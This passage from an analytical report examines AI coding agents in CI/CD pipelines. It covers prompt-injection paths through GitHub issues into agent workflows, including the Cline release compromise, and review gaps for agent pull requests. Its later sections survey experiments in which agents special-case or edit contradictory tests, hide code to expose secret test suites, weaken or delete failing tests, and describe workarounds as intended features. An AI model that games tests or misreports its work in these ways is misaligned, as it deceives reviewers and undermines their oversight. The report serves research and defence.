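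The assumed attacker is an outsider or a contributor with few rights, who can open issues, comment and submit pull requests. The attacker can't edit workflow files, change settings or read secrets, and hasn't broken into GitHub, the runner, the model provider or a maintainer's account. These assumptions are modest for a public project, where most strangers already have this level of access.

The researchers' tool uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program. It marks fields such as an issue's title and traces them through variables, scripts and jobs. If marked text enters a model's prompt, the tool also marks the model's answer, because the text may have influenced it. The tool then checks whether a restriction would keep the attacker out. It doesn't count a sentence telling the model to ignore injected instructions as a restriction, so it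 would disregard that advice in the 9.4% of gh-aw files that include it.

The researchers distinguish two patterns. In Prompt-to-Agent, the text reaches an agent that has tools and may itself take an unwanted action. In Prompt-to-Script, a model, which may have no tools, returns an answer and a later script acts on it. A workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository contained both patterns. An agent read new issues and suggested labels, and a script then applied them.

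The tool found 881 workflows with a path from outside text to a sensitive action. Effective restrictions blocked the path in 362 of them. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 and judged 496 to be exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows. Among the exploitable workflows, 419 involved a script and 103 involved an agent, with 26 counted in both groups.

The results differ greatly by action:

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
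|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

I calculated the shares from the researchers' counts. They change how I read the headline number, because ai-inference accounts for four-fifths of the confirmed cases and is not an agent. It sends a prompt to a model and returns text. Only the 103 remaining cases involve agents that can act through tools. Claude-code-action is by far the most popular of the five actions but has hardly any confirmed cases. Only claude-code-action and codex-action have a built-in control on who can start the agent. Different uses may explain part of the gap, but the pattern supports the researchers' view that vendors should build restrictions into their actions. Only 56 of the 881 workflows had an effective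 restriction that their authors had written themselves.

"Exploitable" covers very different kinds of harm. In some cases, an attacker could make a workflow apply the wrong label to an issue, while in others they could influence commands on the runner. The researchers found that 391 cases involved writing to GitHub or calling its API and 307 involved running commands or tools, with many involving both. Issue text was the source in 429 cases and pull-request text in 50, so the sample is closer to issue handling than to testing.

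The evidence for the 496 is mostly the judgment of the people who built the tool. They formally reported 85 previously unknown cases, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the 26 that received a response. The cases that received no response remain unconfirmed by maintainers. The tool also misses some vulnerabilities. The researchers found 13 in a sample of 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised.

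The tool can also miss outside text that a test agent reads, because it traces only text that the workflow inserts into a prompt. If the workflow gives the agent just the number of a failed run and the agent fetches the log itself, the workflow file contains no such path to trace. The researchers recommend a similar arrangement for issues, with the agent fetching the text through restricted commands. This keeps outside text out of the main instructions, which may help, but I wouldn't treat it as a complete defence.

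### How a pipeline adds to an agent's authority

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. It's a sensible place to run an agent, but its limits apply only inside it. If the agent can start another pipeline, that pipeline runs outside the sandbox with its own credentials, which may allow it to deploy software or change a live database. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this privilege amplification.

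An agent's tests can use or expose credentials that the agent lacks, even when every part of the system works as designed. This is easy to overlook because a test is itself a program. An agent might be able to write test files but have no access to the staging database. If it adds a test and the normal pipeline runs the whole suite with the database password, the agent's code has used a credential that the agent never held. If the test also prints the password to a log that the agent can read, the agent has the credential too.

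An assessment of an agent's authority has to include every pipeline that the agent can start or whose code it can change. If a person must approve the agent's change before the privileged run, the agent can't trigger that run on its own. GitHub's approval step for pull requests opened with the workflow token can provide this check, unless the team has switched to another token.

Goel, who works at Microsoft, ran a small experiment with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. Goel gave it four artificial scenarios and ran each ten times without a defence and ten times with one. In the pipeline scenario, secrets leaked in all ten unprotected runs and in none of the runs where a policy check examined the pipeline script first. In the prompt-injection scenario, filtering the text reduced unsafe runs from nine to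 five out of ten.

The experiment shows that these failures can happen, and Goel doesn't claim that it shows how often they happen in practice. The scenarios were designed to provoke them, and with only ten runs, a defence that still failed 20% of the time would have about a one in nine chance of showing no failures. I find the contrast between the defences more informative. Checking what the pipeline was about to do worked better than trying to clean up everything the agent read.

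### The Cline release of February 2026

The compromise of Cline, a popular AI coding tool, shows how an agent with a minor task can endanger a project's releases. Cline's maintainers used an agent based on Claude to sort new issues. Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the agent had broad privileges and that anyone with a GitHub account could influence it through an issue.

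The sorting agent's workflow wasn't supposed to publish anything, but it shared a file cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly builds, as the developer Simon Willison (2026) explains. Someone who gained control of the agent could tamper with the cached files to get the publishing credentials. Those credentials could publish the versions that ordinary users install as well as the nightly builds.

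On February 17, an unknown party used a compromised token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) says the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent. The attacker could have added something much more harmful. The package was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Fewer machines may have been affected, since one machine can download a package more than once. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

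*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a newsletter article, dates Khan's private report to January 1 and says that Cline failed to respond. Khan published the flaw on February 9 and gives that date as the end of the vulnerable period. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), from a company that sells security tools, says the release on February 17 exploited the same flaw. If both accounts are right, the attacker probably took the token before February 9, and it still worked eight days later. Fixing the flaw would then not have been enough, because a stolen token works until someone revokes it.

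Cline revoked the token afterwards and switched its publishing process to OpenID Connect, which lets a pipeline prove its identity for each release without a stored long-lived token. This change would not stop a stranger from influencing an agent, so separating low-trust from high-trust workflows still matters.

### gh-aw's separation of reading from writing

GitHub designed gh-aw on the assumption that an agent may try to do things it shouldn't. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in an ordinary GitHub workflow runs in one trust domain, so an agent on the runner may be able to read credentials intended for other steps. gh-aw puts barriers between the agent and those credentials.

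The agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment on the runner, with read-only access to the repository. The credentials for the model and for outside tools stay in separate containers, which forward the agent's requests. An injected instruction to reveal the model key should fail because the agent doesn't have the key. The agent's network traffic goes through a firewall that allows only listed sites.

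If the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, it can only submit a proposal. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes what happens next:

1. gh-aw stores the proposal until the agent has finished.
2. Fixed rules check it, for example for the number of pull requests and for secrets in the text.
3. A second AI agent, with no write permissions, looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
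4. A separate job with only the necessary write permissions makes the change.

This is a strong design for the problems described above. Even an agent that a stranger fully controls can't write to the repository directly, and the fixed limits still apply to it. I would rely least on the second agent, because it uses the same AI engine as the first by default and it reads material that an attacker may have influenced. GitHub also gives no figure for how often it catches a harmful change.

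The protections depend on the configuration. gh-aw's strict mode, on by default, rejects write permissions for the agent, but InfoQ notes that if a workflow has direct write permissions, the protections don't cover them. The gap for custom jobs, mentioned earlier, matters because a team can give such a job any credential. A custom job that deploys whatever the agent produced would undo much of the separation.

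Test suites often need credentials and network access that these limits restrict. If a suite needs a database password and the agent runs it inside the container, the password has to be in the container too, where the agent can read it. The staging system also has to be on the list of permitted sites. A read-only GitHub token doesn't stop a test from deleting database records. It is safer to have an ordinary script run the suite in a separate job and give the agent only the results, although this is inconvenient if the agent needs to try several repairs.

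Rojas reports that gh-aw is available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans, but only 377 of the 4,598 repositories with current agent workflows in GHAgentCI use it. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 50.8% of 1,120 gh-aw source files set their own network policy and 2.7% explicitly configure a sandbox. Most workflow authors don't need to configure one, because gh-aw isolates the agent by default.

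### What happened after the file was written

A workflow file describes runs that may never take place. A condition may never be met, a credential may have expired, or the owners may have disabled the workflow in GitHub's settings. For this reason, Ogenrwot and colleagues describe their records as declarations, not observed executions. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when deciding which flaws to report first. Of the 343 previously unknown flaws, they prioritized the 187 in repositories with at least one star or a record of a successful run. The other 156 were in repositories with neither, so some of those vulnerable workflows may never have run.

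Because GHAgentCI leaves out forks, it can also miss workflows that are running. A fork can run the workflows it inherits, as happened with the dotnet/runtime scanner. A workflow file that looks correct can also fail when it runs. The dotnet/runtime feedback agent failed when it tried to push its changes, and the maintainers could see this only from the runs.

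## What run records and pull requests show about unreviewed changes

GitHub records the outcome of each workflow run and the discussion under each pull request. Researchers have used these records to study how often agents' changes pass the pipeline and whether a person reviews them before the merge. Their studies mix agents that worked alone with agents that a developer was guiding, so they are indirect evidence about unattended runs. Three of the studies start from the same 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, taken from the popular repositories in AIDev, a much larger public collection. Agreement between these three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies with independent samples.

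### How often agents' changes pass the pipeline

In *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026) analyzed 61,837 runs that agents' pull requests started in 2,355 repositories. They kept only runs that ended in success or failure. The table leaves out 558 runs from repositories with no recorded programming language.

| Agent | Runs | Share that succeeded |
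|---|---|---|
| Devin | 43,852 | 77.4% |
| Copilot | 14,179 | 93.3% |
| Cursor | 3,031 | 72.4% |
| Codex | 180 | 94.4% |
| Claude | 37 | 64.9% |

The study names Claude as the least reliable agent based on 24 successes in 37 runs. Even if those runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 49% to 78%, which includes the figures for Cursor and Devin. The runs probably aren't independent, because one pull request can start many of them. Where the study reports both numbers, 2,519 pull requests produced 9,012 failed runs, an average of about 3.6 each, so one bad change can count several times.

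A failed run can also be a good result if the pipeline caught a mistake before anyone merged it. Other runs fail because of a flaky test or an expired password, and those failures are little evidence of how well the agent works. The study has no matching figures for people's pull requests in the same repositories, so it can't show whether 77% is poor or normal.

Shah and colleagues also found that repositories with more agent pull requests tended to have lower success rates. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.34. The researchers call this weak and say only that more agent activity "may" degrade a pipeline's performance. Project size could explain the correlation, since large projects may attract more agent pull requests and also run longer and stricter tests. Low success rates could also lead to more agent pull requests, if teams send agents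 to repair pipelines that often fail.

Differences in the number of runs per repository could also produce part of the correlation. If every run had an 80% chance of success, four in five repositories with a single run would have a perfect record, while a repository with 100 runs would almost never have one. The busier repositories would rank lower even though their pipelines were just as reliable. The study doesn't report a minimum number of runs per repository. Comparing the same repositories before and after they adopted agents would be more informative.

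The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, so they don't show how reliable the agents of 2026 are.

### Agents that edit the pipeline configuration

An agent that edits a pipeline's configuration files can change how the pipeline checks its work. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, measured how often agents make such edits in AIDev's popular repositories. These edits made up 7,817 of 711,923 file changes, about 1.1%, but appeared in 2,383 pull requests, about one in 14.

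Maintainers merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed the pipeline and 71.8% of the others, but the difference varied widely by agent. They merged pipeline changes more often than other work from Copilot (59% against 41%) and Devin (63% against 53%), and less often from Codex (77% against 83%). Part of the overall gap may therefore come from which agents made the changes.

Runs succeeded at almost the same rate on pull requests with pipeline changes (75.6%) and without them (74.9%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. That is fair as far as whether the pipelines ran, and it counts against the fear that agents routinely break them. But success is an imperfect measure of pipeline changes, because an agent can make a pipeline pass by repairing it or by removing the check that failed.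 Ghaleb acknowledges that build success may not fully capture correctness.

The two studies also rank the agents' reliability differently. Codex has the highest success rate in Shah and colleagues' study (94%) and the lowest in Ghaleb's (64%), while Copilot's rate is 93% in the first and 69% to 75% in the second. Shah and colleagues kept only runs they could attribute to the agents, which left just 180 for Codex, whereas Ghaleb used 99,930 runs and also recorded cancellations. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing an agent.

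### How many merged changes had no human reviewer

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull-request histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026 for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of AI agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which was about 14%. Over the same period, the share of repositories that merged every agent pull request without review fell from 34% to 13%.

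This is evidence in favor of the agents, or at least of the teams that use them. It is less clear whether the reviews were independent. The next table shows who reviewed merged pull requests, averaged across projects. Its figures for no review are higher than 12% because they include the early months and weight all projects equally, regardless of size.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
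|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For an agent's pull request, "author" in this table means the developer who invoked the agent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether the agent is considered the author or a tool. If the agent is the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and agents' changes receive more independent review than people's. If it is a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and independent review has fallen sharply.

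A developer who wrote an unattended agent's instructions in March and receives its pull request in June hasn't followed the work, so they may read it with fresh eyes. But they also chose the task and may be inclined to trust the result, which is a reason to have a second person review it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from AIDev. Of the 33,596 pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by other agents, and 15.9% were reviewed with a person taking part. These figures include pull requests that were never merged, many of which may not have been worth reviewing. A pull request without comments also counts as unreviewed, even if someone read it and approved it silently.

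In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. A large part of the 61.4% therefore seems to reflect how little these projects review pull requests in general.

About 26% of reviewers' comments on agents' changes were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's changes. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failed check can take part in a review without judging the code.

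### Ways around a reviewer

Automatic merging is the simplest way for a change to go unreviewed. A developer can tell GitHub to merge a pull request as soon as it meets the repository's conditions. If those conditions require passing tests but not approval, nobody has to look at the change. This works well for routine updates in a project with thorough tests, but any fault the tests miss goes into the main code.

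In May 2025, the median agent pull request in Agarwal and colleagues' data merged after about 20 minutes, compared with about five hours for a person's. By early 2026, the medians were two to three hours for agents and about eight hours for people. These times are consistent with some automatic merging but don't prove it, because a developer can review a small change properly in 20 minutes. The researchers also found that 50.2% of agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's.

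A direct push leaves even less evidence. An agent with write access can add changes to an unprotected main branch without opening a pull request, so studies of pull requests can't count these cases. Pushing to a branch that already has an open pull request is less risky, since the usual review still comes before the merge. GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button on a failed run's page that starts an agent. The agent investigates the failure, pushes a fix to the developer's branch and then tags the developer for review, so the fix is on the branch before anyone has read it.

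A person can also approve a change without reading it, and the records hardly show this. Duma and colleagues put a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") in the same category as a detailed criticism because their attempts to separate the two were unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. This finding is compatible with the fall in unreviewed merges, since people can review more changes but less thoroughly.

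There is also evidence that AI-generated code gets more attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. Reviewers may have been careful, or the code may have needed more correction, but either explanation would mean that some reviewers were reading the code.

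An agent that can't fix a failing test may also make the pipeline pass by deleting the test, skipping it or changing it to accept the wrong answer. A person may well want such a change for a flaky test, and the dotnet/runtime scanner opens pull requests for that purpose. A reviewer has to decide whether the test or the code was wrong.

Reviewers are also more likely to skip agents' test changes than any other kind of change agents make. In projects that merge some pull requests without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' test changes had no human review, compared with 41% of refactorings (reorganized code that should behave as before) and 25% of bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate varied only from 8% to 14% by kind of change. The researchers suggest that projects skip review when a change seems low-risk.

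That is a sensible way to save effort when a test is newly added. A loosened test is more dangerous than it looks, because it makes every later change easier to merge, including changes by people. The 69% figure covers both added and weakened tests, so it doesn't show how often reviewers miss weakened ones. Measuring how readily agents weaken a test to make it pass would take controlled experiments.

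None of these studies tracks how many of the changes maintainers reverted after merging them. The studies show how much recorded attention a change received, but not whether more attention would have prevented a fault.

### When another agent reviews the change

Since September 2026, an agent's approval can count toward the number a GitHub repository requires for a merge. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduces the option in public preview. Copilot now assesses in every review whether the pull request is ready. By default this assessment is only advice, but an administrator can let Copilot submit an actual approval. New commits cancel the approval.

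A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent, which works on tasks in the background. The announcement of approvals does not exclude these pull requests. A repository that requires one approval could therefore accept a change that one Copilot agent wrote and another approved, and if the repository merges automatically, no person needs to read the change.

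A second agent is useful if it finds errors the first one missed. In September 2026, GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* announced that Copilot would use more command-line tools to check the code under review, which should catch more errors than reading alone. But two agents built on similar models may overlook the same errors. If each missed 10% of errors independently, only 1% would get past both, whereas the second review would add nothing if both always missed the same 10%.

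Since the same update, when Copilot reviews code again, it marks its earlier comments as resolved if a developer has pushed changes that address them. This saves clicking, but resolved comments no longer show that a person judged the corrections adequate.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, finds that maintainers merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by agents, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Developers abandoned 34.9% of the agent-reviewed pull requests and 21.6% of the human-reviewed ones. The study also examines 98 of the closed pull requests that only agents had reviewed. In 60.2% of these, no more than 30% of the feedback was useful by the study's measure.

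They conclude that noisy feedback increases the risk of abandonment. It may, but people also choose which pull requests to review, so a change that nobody wanted would probably have received only an agent's review and been abandoned regardless of the feedback. Merge rates are also a weak measure of quality. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 64 features of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether a pull request was merged. These results also predate Copilot's ability to approve pull requests, so they can't show what happens when an agent's review satisfies a merge rule.

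Administrators can restrict Copilot's approvals to certain file paths. If they allowed approvals for documentation but not for tests or workflow files, a person would stay involved in changes where an unnoticed mistake affects later checks.

### GitHub's approval step before workflows run

By default, when Copilot's cloud agent pushes a change to a pull request, GitHub does not run the repository's workflows until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares the agent to an outside contributor to an open-source project, whose code could reach a workflow's tokens and secrets.

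GitHub tells the person approving a workflow run to inspect the proposed changes first, especially any edits to workflow files. This approval permits only the run, not a merge, so a developer who wants to know whether the tests pass has a good reason to approve early and read the code afterwards. By then, a harmful change could already have exposed the secrets.

The step is especially inconvenient for unattended work. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* gives the example of an agent that looks for failing tests each night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. The repository's tests do not run on that fix until someone arrives in the morning. The agent can still run tests in its own environment, but it may lack the credentials or machines that the full pipeline uses.

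Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to switch off the approval requirement. In an August version of its documentation, GitHub still lists approval as the default and warns that without it, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Switching it off speeds up the cycle of attempts and test results, but removes the only point at which a person must act before the code runs with those permissions. This is easier to justify in a repository whose workflows only compile code than in one whose tests have access to a password for a live database.

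GitHub attributes an automation's pull request to the user who created the automation, and that user can't approve it. If the repository requires an approval, a second person normally has to give it, unless the administrators have allowed Copilot to do so. A nightly agent's non-draft pull request could reach the main code without any human action if Copilot can approve it, workflows don't need approval to run, and merging is automatic. GitHub won't merge a draft until someone marks it as ready.

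The instructions behind an automation can also go unreviewed. A gh-aw workflow is a file in the repository, so colleagues can discuss changes to it in a pull request. GitHub stores automations separately, without version history, and only their creator can see them in the settings. Anyone with write access can create one. Administrators can read each session's prompt and log after it starts, but they have no list of upcoming runs.

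Automations are among the clearest examples of unattended work, but they are available only in private and internal repositories, so the research on public pull requests can't include their output.

### What companies report

Companies that use these agents report large savings, mostly in the time between a failure and a diagnosis or a proposed fix. At Red Hat, a nightly build for many types of processor typically left 80 failed jobs on a Monday morning, with logs of up to 50,000 lines each. Shaw and Lustosa (2026) explain in *How we cut CI failure triage from hours to minutes using AI* that one missing dependency could cause many of these failures. An engineer had to read enough of the logs to find out which failures had the same cause.

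Diagnosing failed builds is a good task for an agent because it involves a lot of reading, the result is a short explanation, and a wrong explanation changes nothing until somebody acts on it. A planning ticket from Red Hat proposes an agent that would run after failed nightly builds, quote the errors, compare them with the code and post a probable cause in the team's chat. Another Red Hat ticket proposes resolving failures automatically where possible, which would bring back all the questions about review.

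Snowflake, a data platform company, uses an agent to repair its internal data pipelines. These pipelines move and transform data on a schedule, so they differ from CI/CD pipelines, but the repair work is similar. Before the agent, someone was paged, searched the logs, wrote and tested a fix, and opened a pull request. The agent now takes under 16 minutes on average from detecting a failure to opening a pull request. A sample configuration limits it to 50 turns and 30 minutes. A person decides whether to merge each pull request, and the team merged hundreds of them over five months.

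The 16 minutes cover only the time until the proposal is ready, and the pipeline may stay broken long after that. If a failure occurs at 2 a.m. and the reviewer arrives at 9 a.m., the repair still takes at least seven hours. The engineer avoids much of the investigation, though, and possibly being woken up.

LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, divides incident response among three agents. According to its *Stories from the Factory Floor*, a triage agent investigates alerts from monitoring and deployment systems. If it considers an incident real and is at least moderately confident, it writes a repair plan. A validator agent checks the plan against the original evidence and can rewrite it, reject it or pass it to a person. An implementation agent then makes the change and asks the engineer on call to review the pull request.

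In this design, the second agent filters plans before they reach the engineer, which may spare the engineer some bad ones. The engineer still reviews every change that passes the filter, so this is more cautious than letting the second agent's approval replace the engineer's, even though both arrangements could use the same models.

These accounts show that engineers use such systems daily and consider them worth keeping. A study of failures alone would miss the tedious work that the agents remove. However, the accounts can't show how much of the improvement the agents caused. A team that installs an agent often improves its logs, alerts and instructions at the same time, and those changes would have helped its engineers even without the agent. Companies are also more likely to write about projects that worked, and Snowflake says that its project inspired products it plans to offer to customers.

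Snowflake reports hundreds of merged pull requests from its agent but doesn't say how many the agent opened. If reviewers merged 300 out of 330, the agent saved them a great deal of work, but if they merged 300 out of 3,000, they spent much of the saved time rejecting bad fixes. Snowflake also gives no figures for reverted changes or reviewers' time.

A company could settle much of this cheaply by randomly assigning similar failures to an agent or an engineer for a month. It would then compare how long the pipeline took to work again, how many hours people spent (including review) and how many fixes someone later had to undo.

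## What controlled experiments show about agents' test verdicts

The record of a merged pull request shows that the tests passed, but not whether the agent fixed the fault. An experiment can show both, because the researchers set the task and know the right answer beforehand. A test verdict is the conclusion that an agent or a person draws from a test run. An agent can get it wrong in several ways:

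- It changes the test, or adds a special case to the code that satisfies the test and does nothing else.
- It dismisses a real failure as flaky.
- It repairs a broken test so that the test runs again but no longer checks what it used to check.
- It reaches different verdicts on the same commit in different runs.

### Tests that contradict the specification

It is often hard to tell whether an agent that passes its tests solved the task honestly or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by taking tasks from two existing programming benchmarks and altering the tests to contradict the written task descriptions. In one example, the description requires a function to return 2 for a certain input, but the test expects 3. A correct solution fails that test, so an agent that passes must have violated the specification. Agents had instructions not to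 edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

Of the two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained puzzles, while SWE-bench contains real problems from large open-source projects, which are closer to a repair agent's work. When one expected value in the tests was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench puzzles and 76% of the SWE-bench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

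Some agents edited the test. Others wrote code that recognised the test's exact input and returned the expected answer. One agent created an object that counted as equal to any text, and another wrote a function that counted its calls so that it could return a different result the second time. When two SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four of these methods.

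### Current models on impossible tasks

Newer models have since replaced most of those models, and results now differ sharply between vendors. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told each agent to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model completed 120 episodes.

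| Model | Cheated | Edited the test file | Clearly explained the conflict after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |

The researchers added Gemini and Kimi after the registered experiment, so they treat those two rows as exploratory. They also had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, read the reasoning behind all 467 cheating episodes, including GPT-5.6 Sol's own. In 97% of the episodes, both judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict, which means that few of the cheats were misunderstandings.

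The agents' reports would have been little help to someone reading them later. In a temperature-conversion task, one test expected 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol added a special case for that value and described it as the test suite's "explicit 100°C calibration expectation", so a hurried reviewer could easily mistake the workaround for an intended feature.

The two Claude models did not keep their perfect record on a different set of tasks. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the Claude 5.5 models on the impossible LiveCodeBench puzzles. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of the 90 puzzles whose tests contained one wrong value, and on none of the 90 whose tests contradicted each other. Opus 5.5 cheated on 5 of 180 puzzles and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Each time, the model cheated by writing a special case into its code.

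Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 0% of episodes in one experiment and 43% of comparable episodes in another. At least two differences between the setups could matter. 100°C is obviously not 210°F, but a wrong number in a hard puzzle is harder to notice. Ozer and Nti's agents also submitted a report, where they could raise the problem, while Ghosh's episodes ended as soon as a submission passed. When Ghosh asked for a report afterwards, the agents admitted the special case in all 55 cheating episodes. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52.

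The wording of the task matters too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the effect of one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, and with no earlier work to look at, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did. A repository that merges automatically when the tests pass has the same rule, even if the prompt doesn't state it.

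Vaid also gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of 172 agents who saw one in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A repository's history is also a record of accepted work that later agents can read, so one merged special case might lead them to add more, though Vaid's experiments didn't test that directly.

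On larger projects, passing tests can overstate the quality of the work even when the task is possible. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 projects, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the features as a user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The researchers use this gap to measure how much agents game the tests, though some of it may be ordinary bugs, which would equally mislead someone relying on the visible tests.

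### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported finding more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

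| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

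METR checked for cheating, but an ordinary pipeline counts every pass as a success, including any obtained by cheating. A team that judges its agent by pass rates alone is therefore using the same scoring that produced the 270-hour figure.

### Repairs that make a test check less

An interface test operates an application through its screens and can break when someone renames a button. Some teams use "self-healing" tests, which an agent repairs when they break. This is a reasonable use of an agent because the application may still work when the test can't find the renamed button.

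Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, analyzed 300 consecutive reports from a system that chose what to test on a company-style web application, wrote the tests and repaired them without human help. Over 126 days, the system got all the tests to pass in seven of ten groups of scenarios, after an average of 4.4 rounds of repair. Only one group passed on the first attempt.

Two of the repairs show how a passing result can mislead. One test required a value to equal 5. In the fourth round of repair, the agent replaced this requirement with a check that accepts almost any value except zero or nothing, so a wrong answer of 7 would pass. In another group, the agent failed several times to repair a navigation test and then deleted it. The final report showed a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

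Lee attributes this to the agent having no reliable record of what each test was meant to check and seeing only whether it passed. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test checks or to which tests run. An agent could still update details such as a button's name without approval, and these updates are probably most of the tedious work.

The system also failed obviously in 113 of the 300 reports, where it produced no test that could run. These reports were consecutive, so the failures look more like one persistent fault than 113 separate mistakes.

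Repairing a whole pipeline is harder than repairing one test. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) collects real failures from active repositories and checks each proposed repair by rerunning the complete GitHub pipeline. Agents did well on failures that a tool had traced to a specific place in the code, but had limited success when the cause was a missing dependency or an environment problem. A repair could still pass this stricter check by weakening a test.

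### Telling flaky failures from real ones

An agent can also unblock a pipeline by declaring a failure harmless. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether a model can recognise a flaky test from its code. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o and two openly available models. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.27 on their main dataset, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

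The models looked much better on the F1 score, a more familiar accuracy measure. One reached 0.89, but calling every test flaky would have scored 0.92, because 85% of the tests in the dataset were flaky.

*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) examined three specialised detectors, one with a published score of 0.98. Many of the non-flaky examples in the data were repaired versions of flaky tests, so a detector could learn to recognise the repair. The researchers rebuilt two of the detectors, replaced those examples and tested on unseen projects. Neither detector did better than giving the same answer every time.

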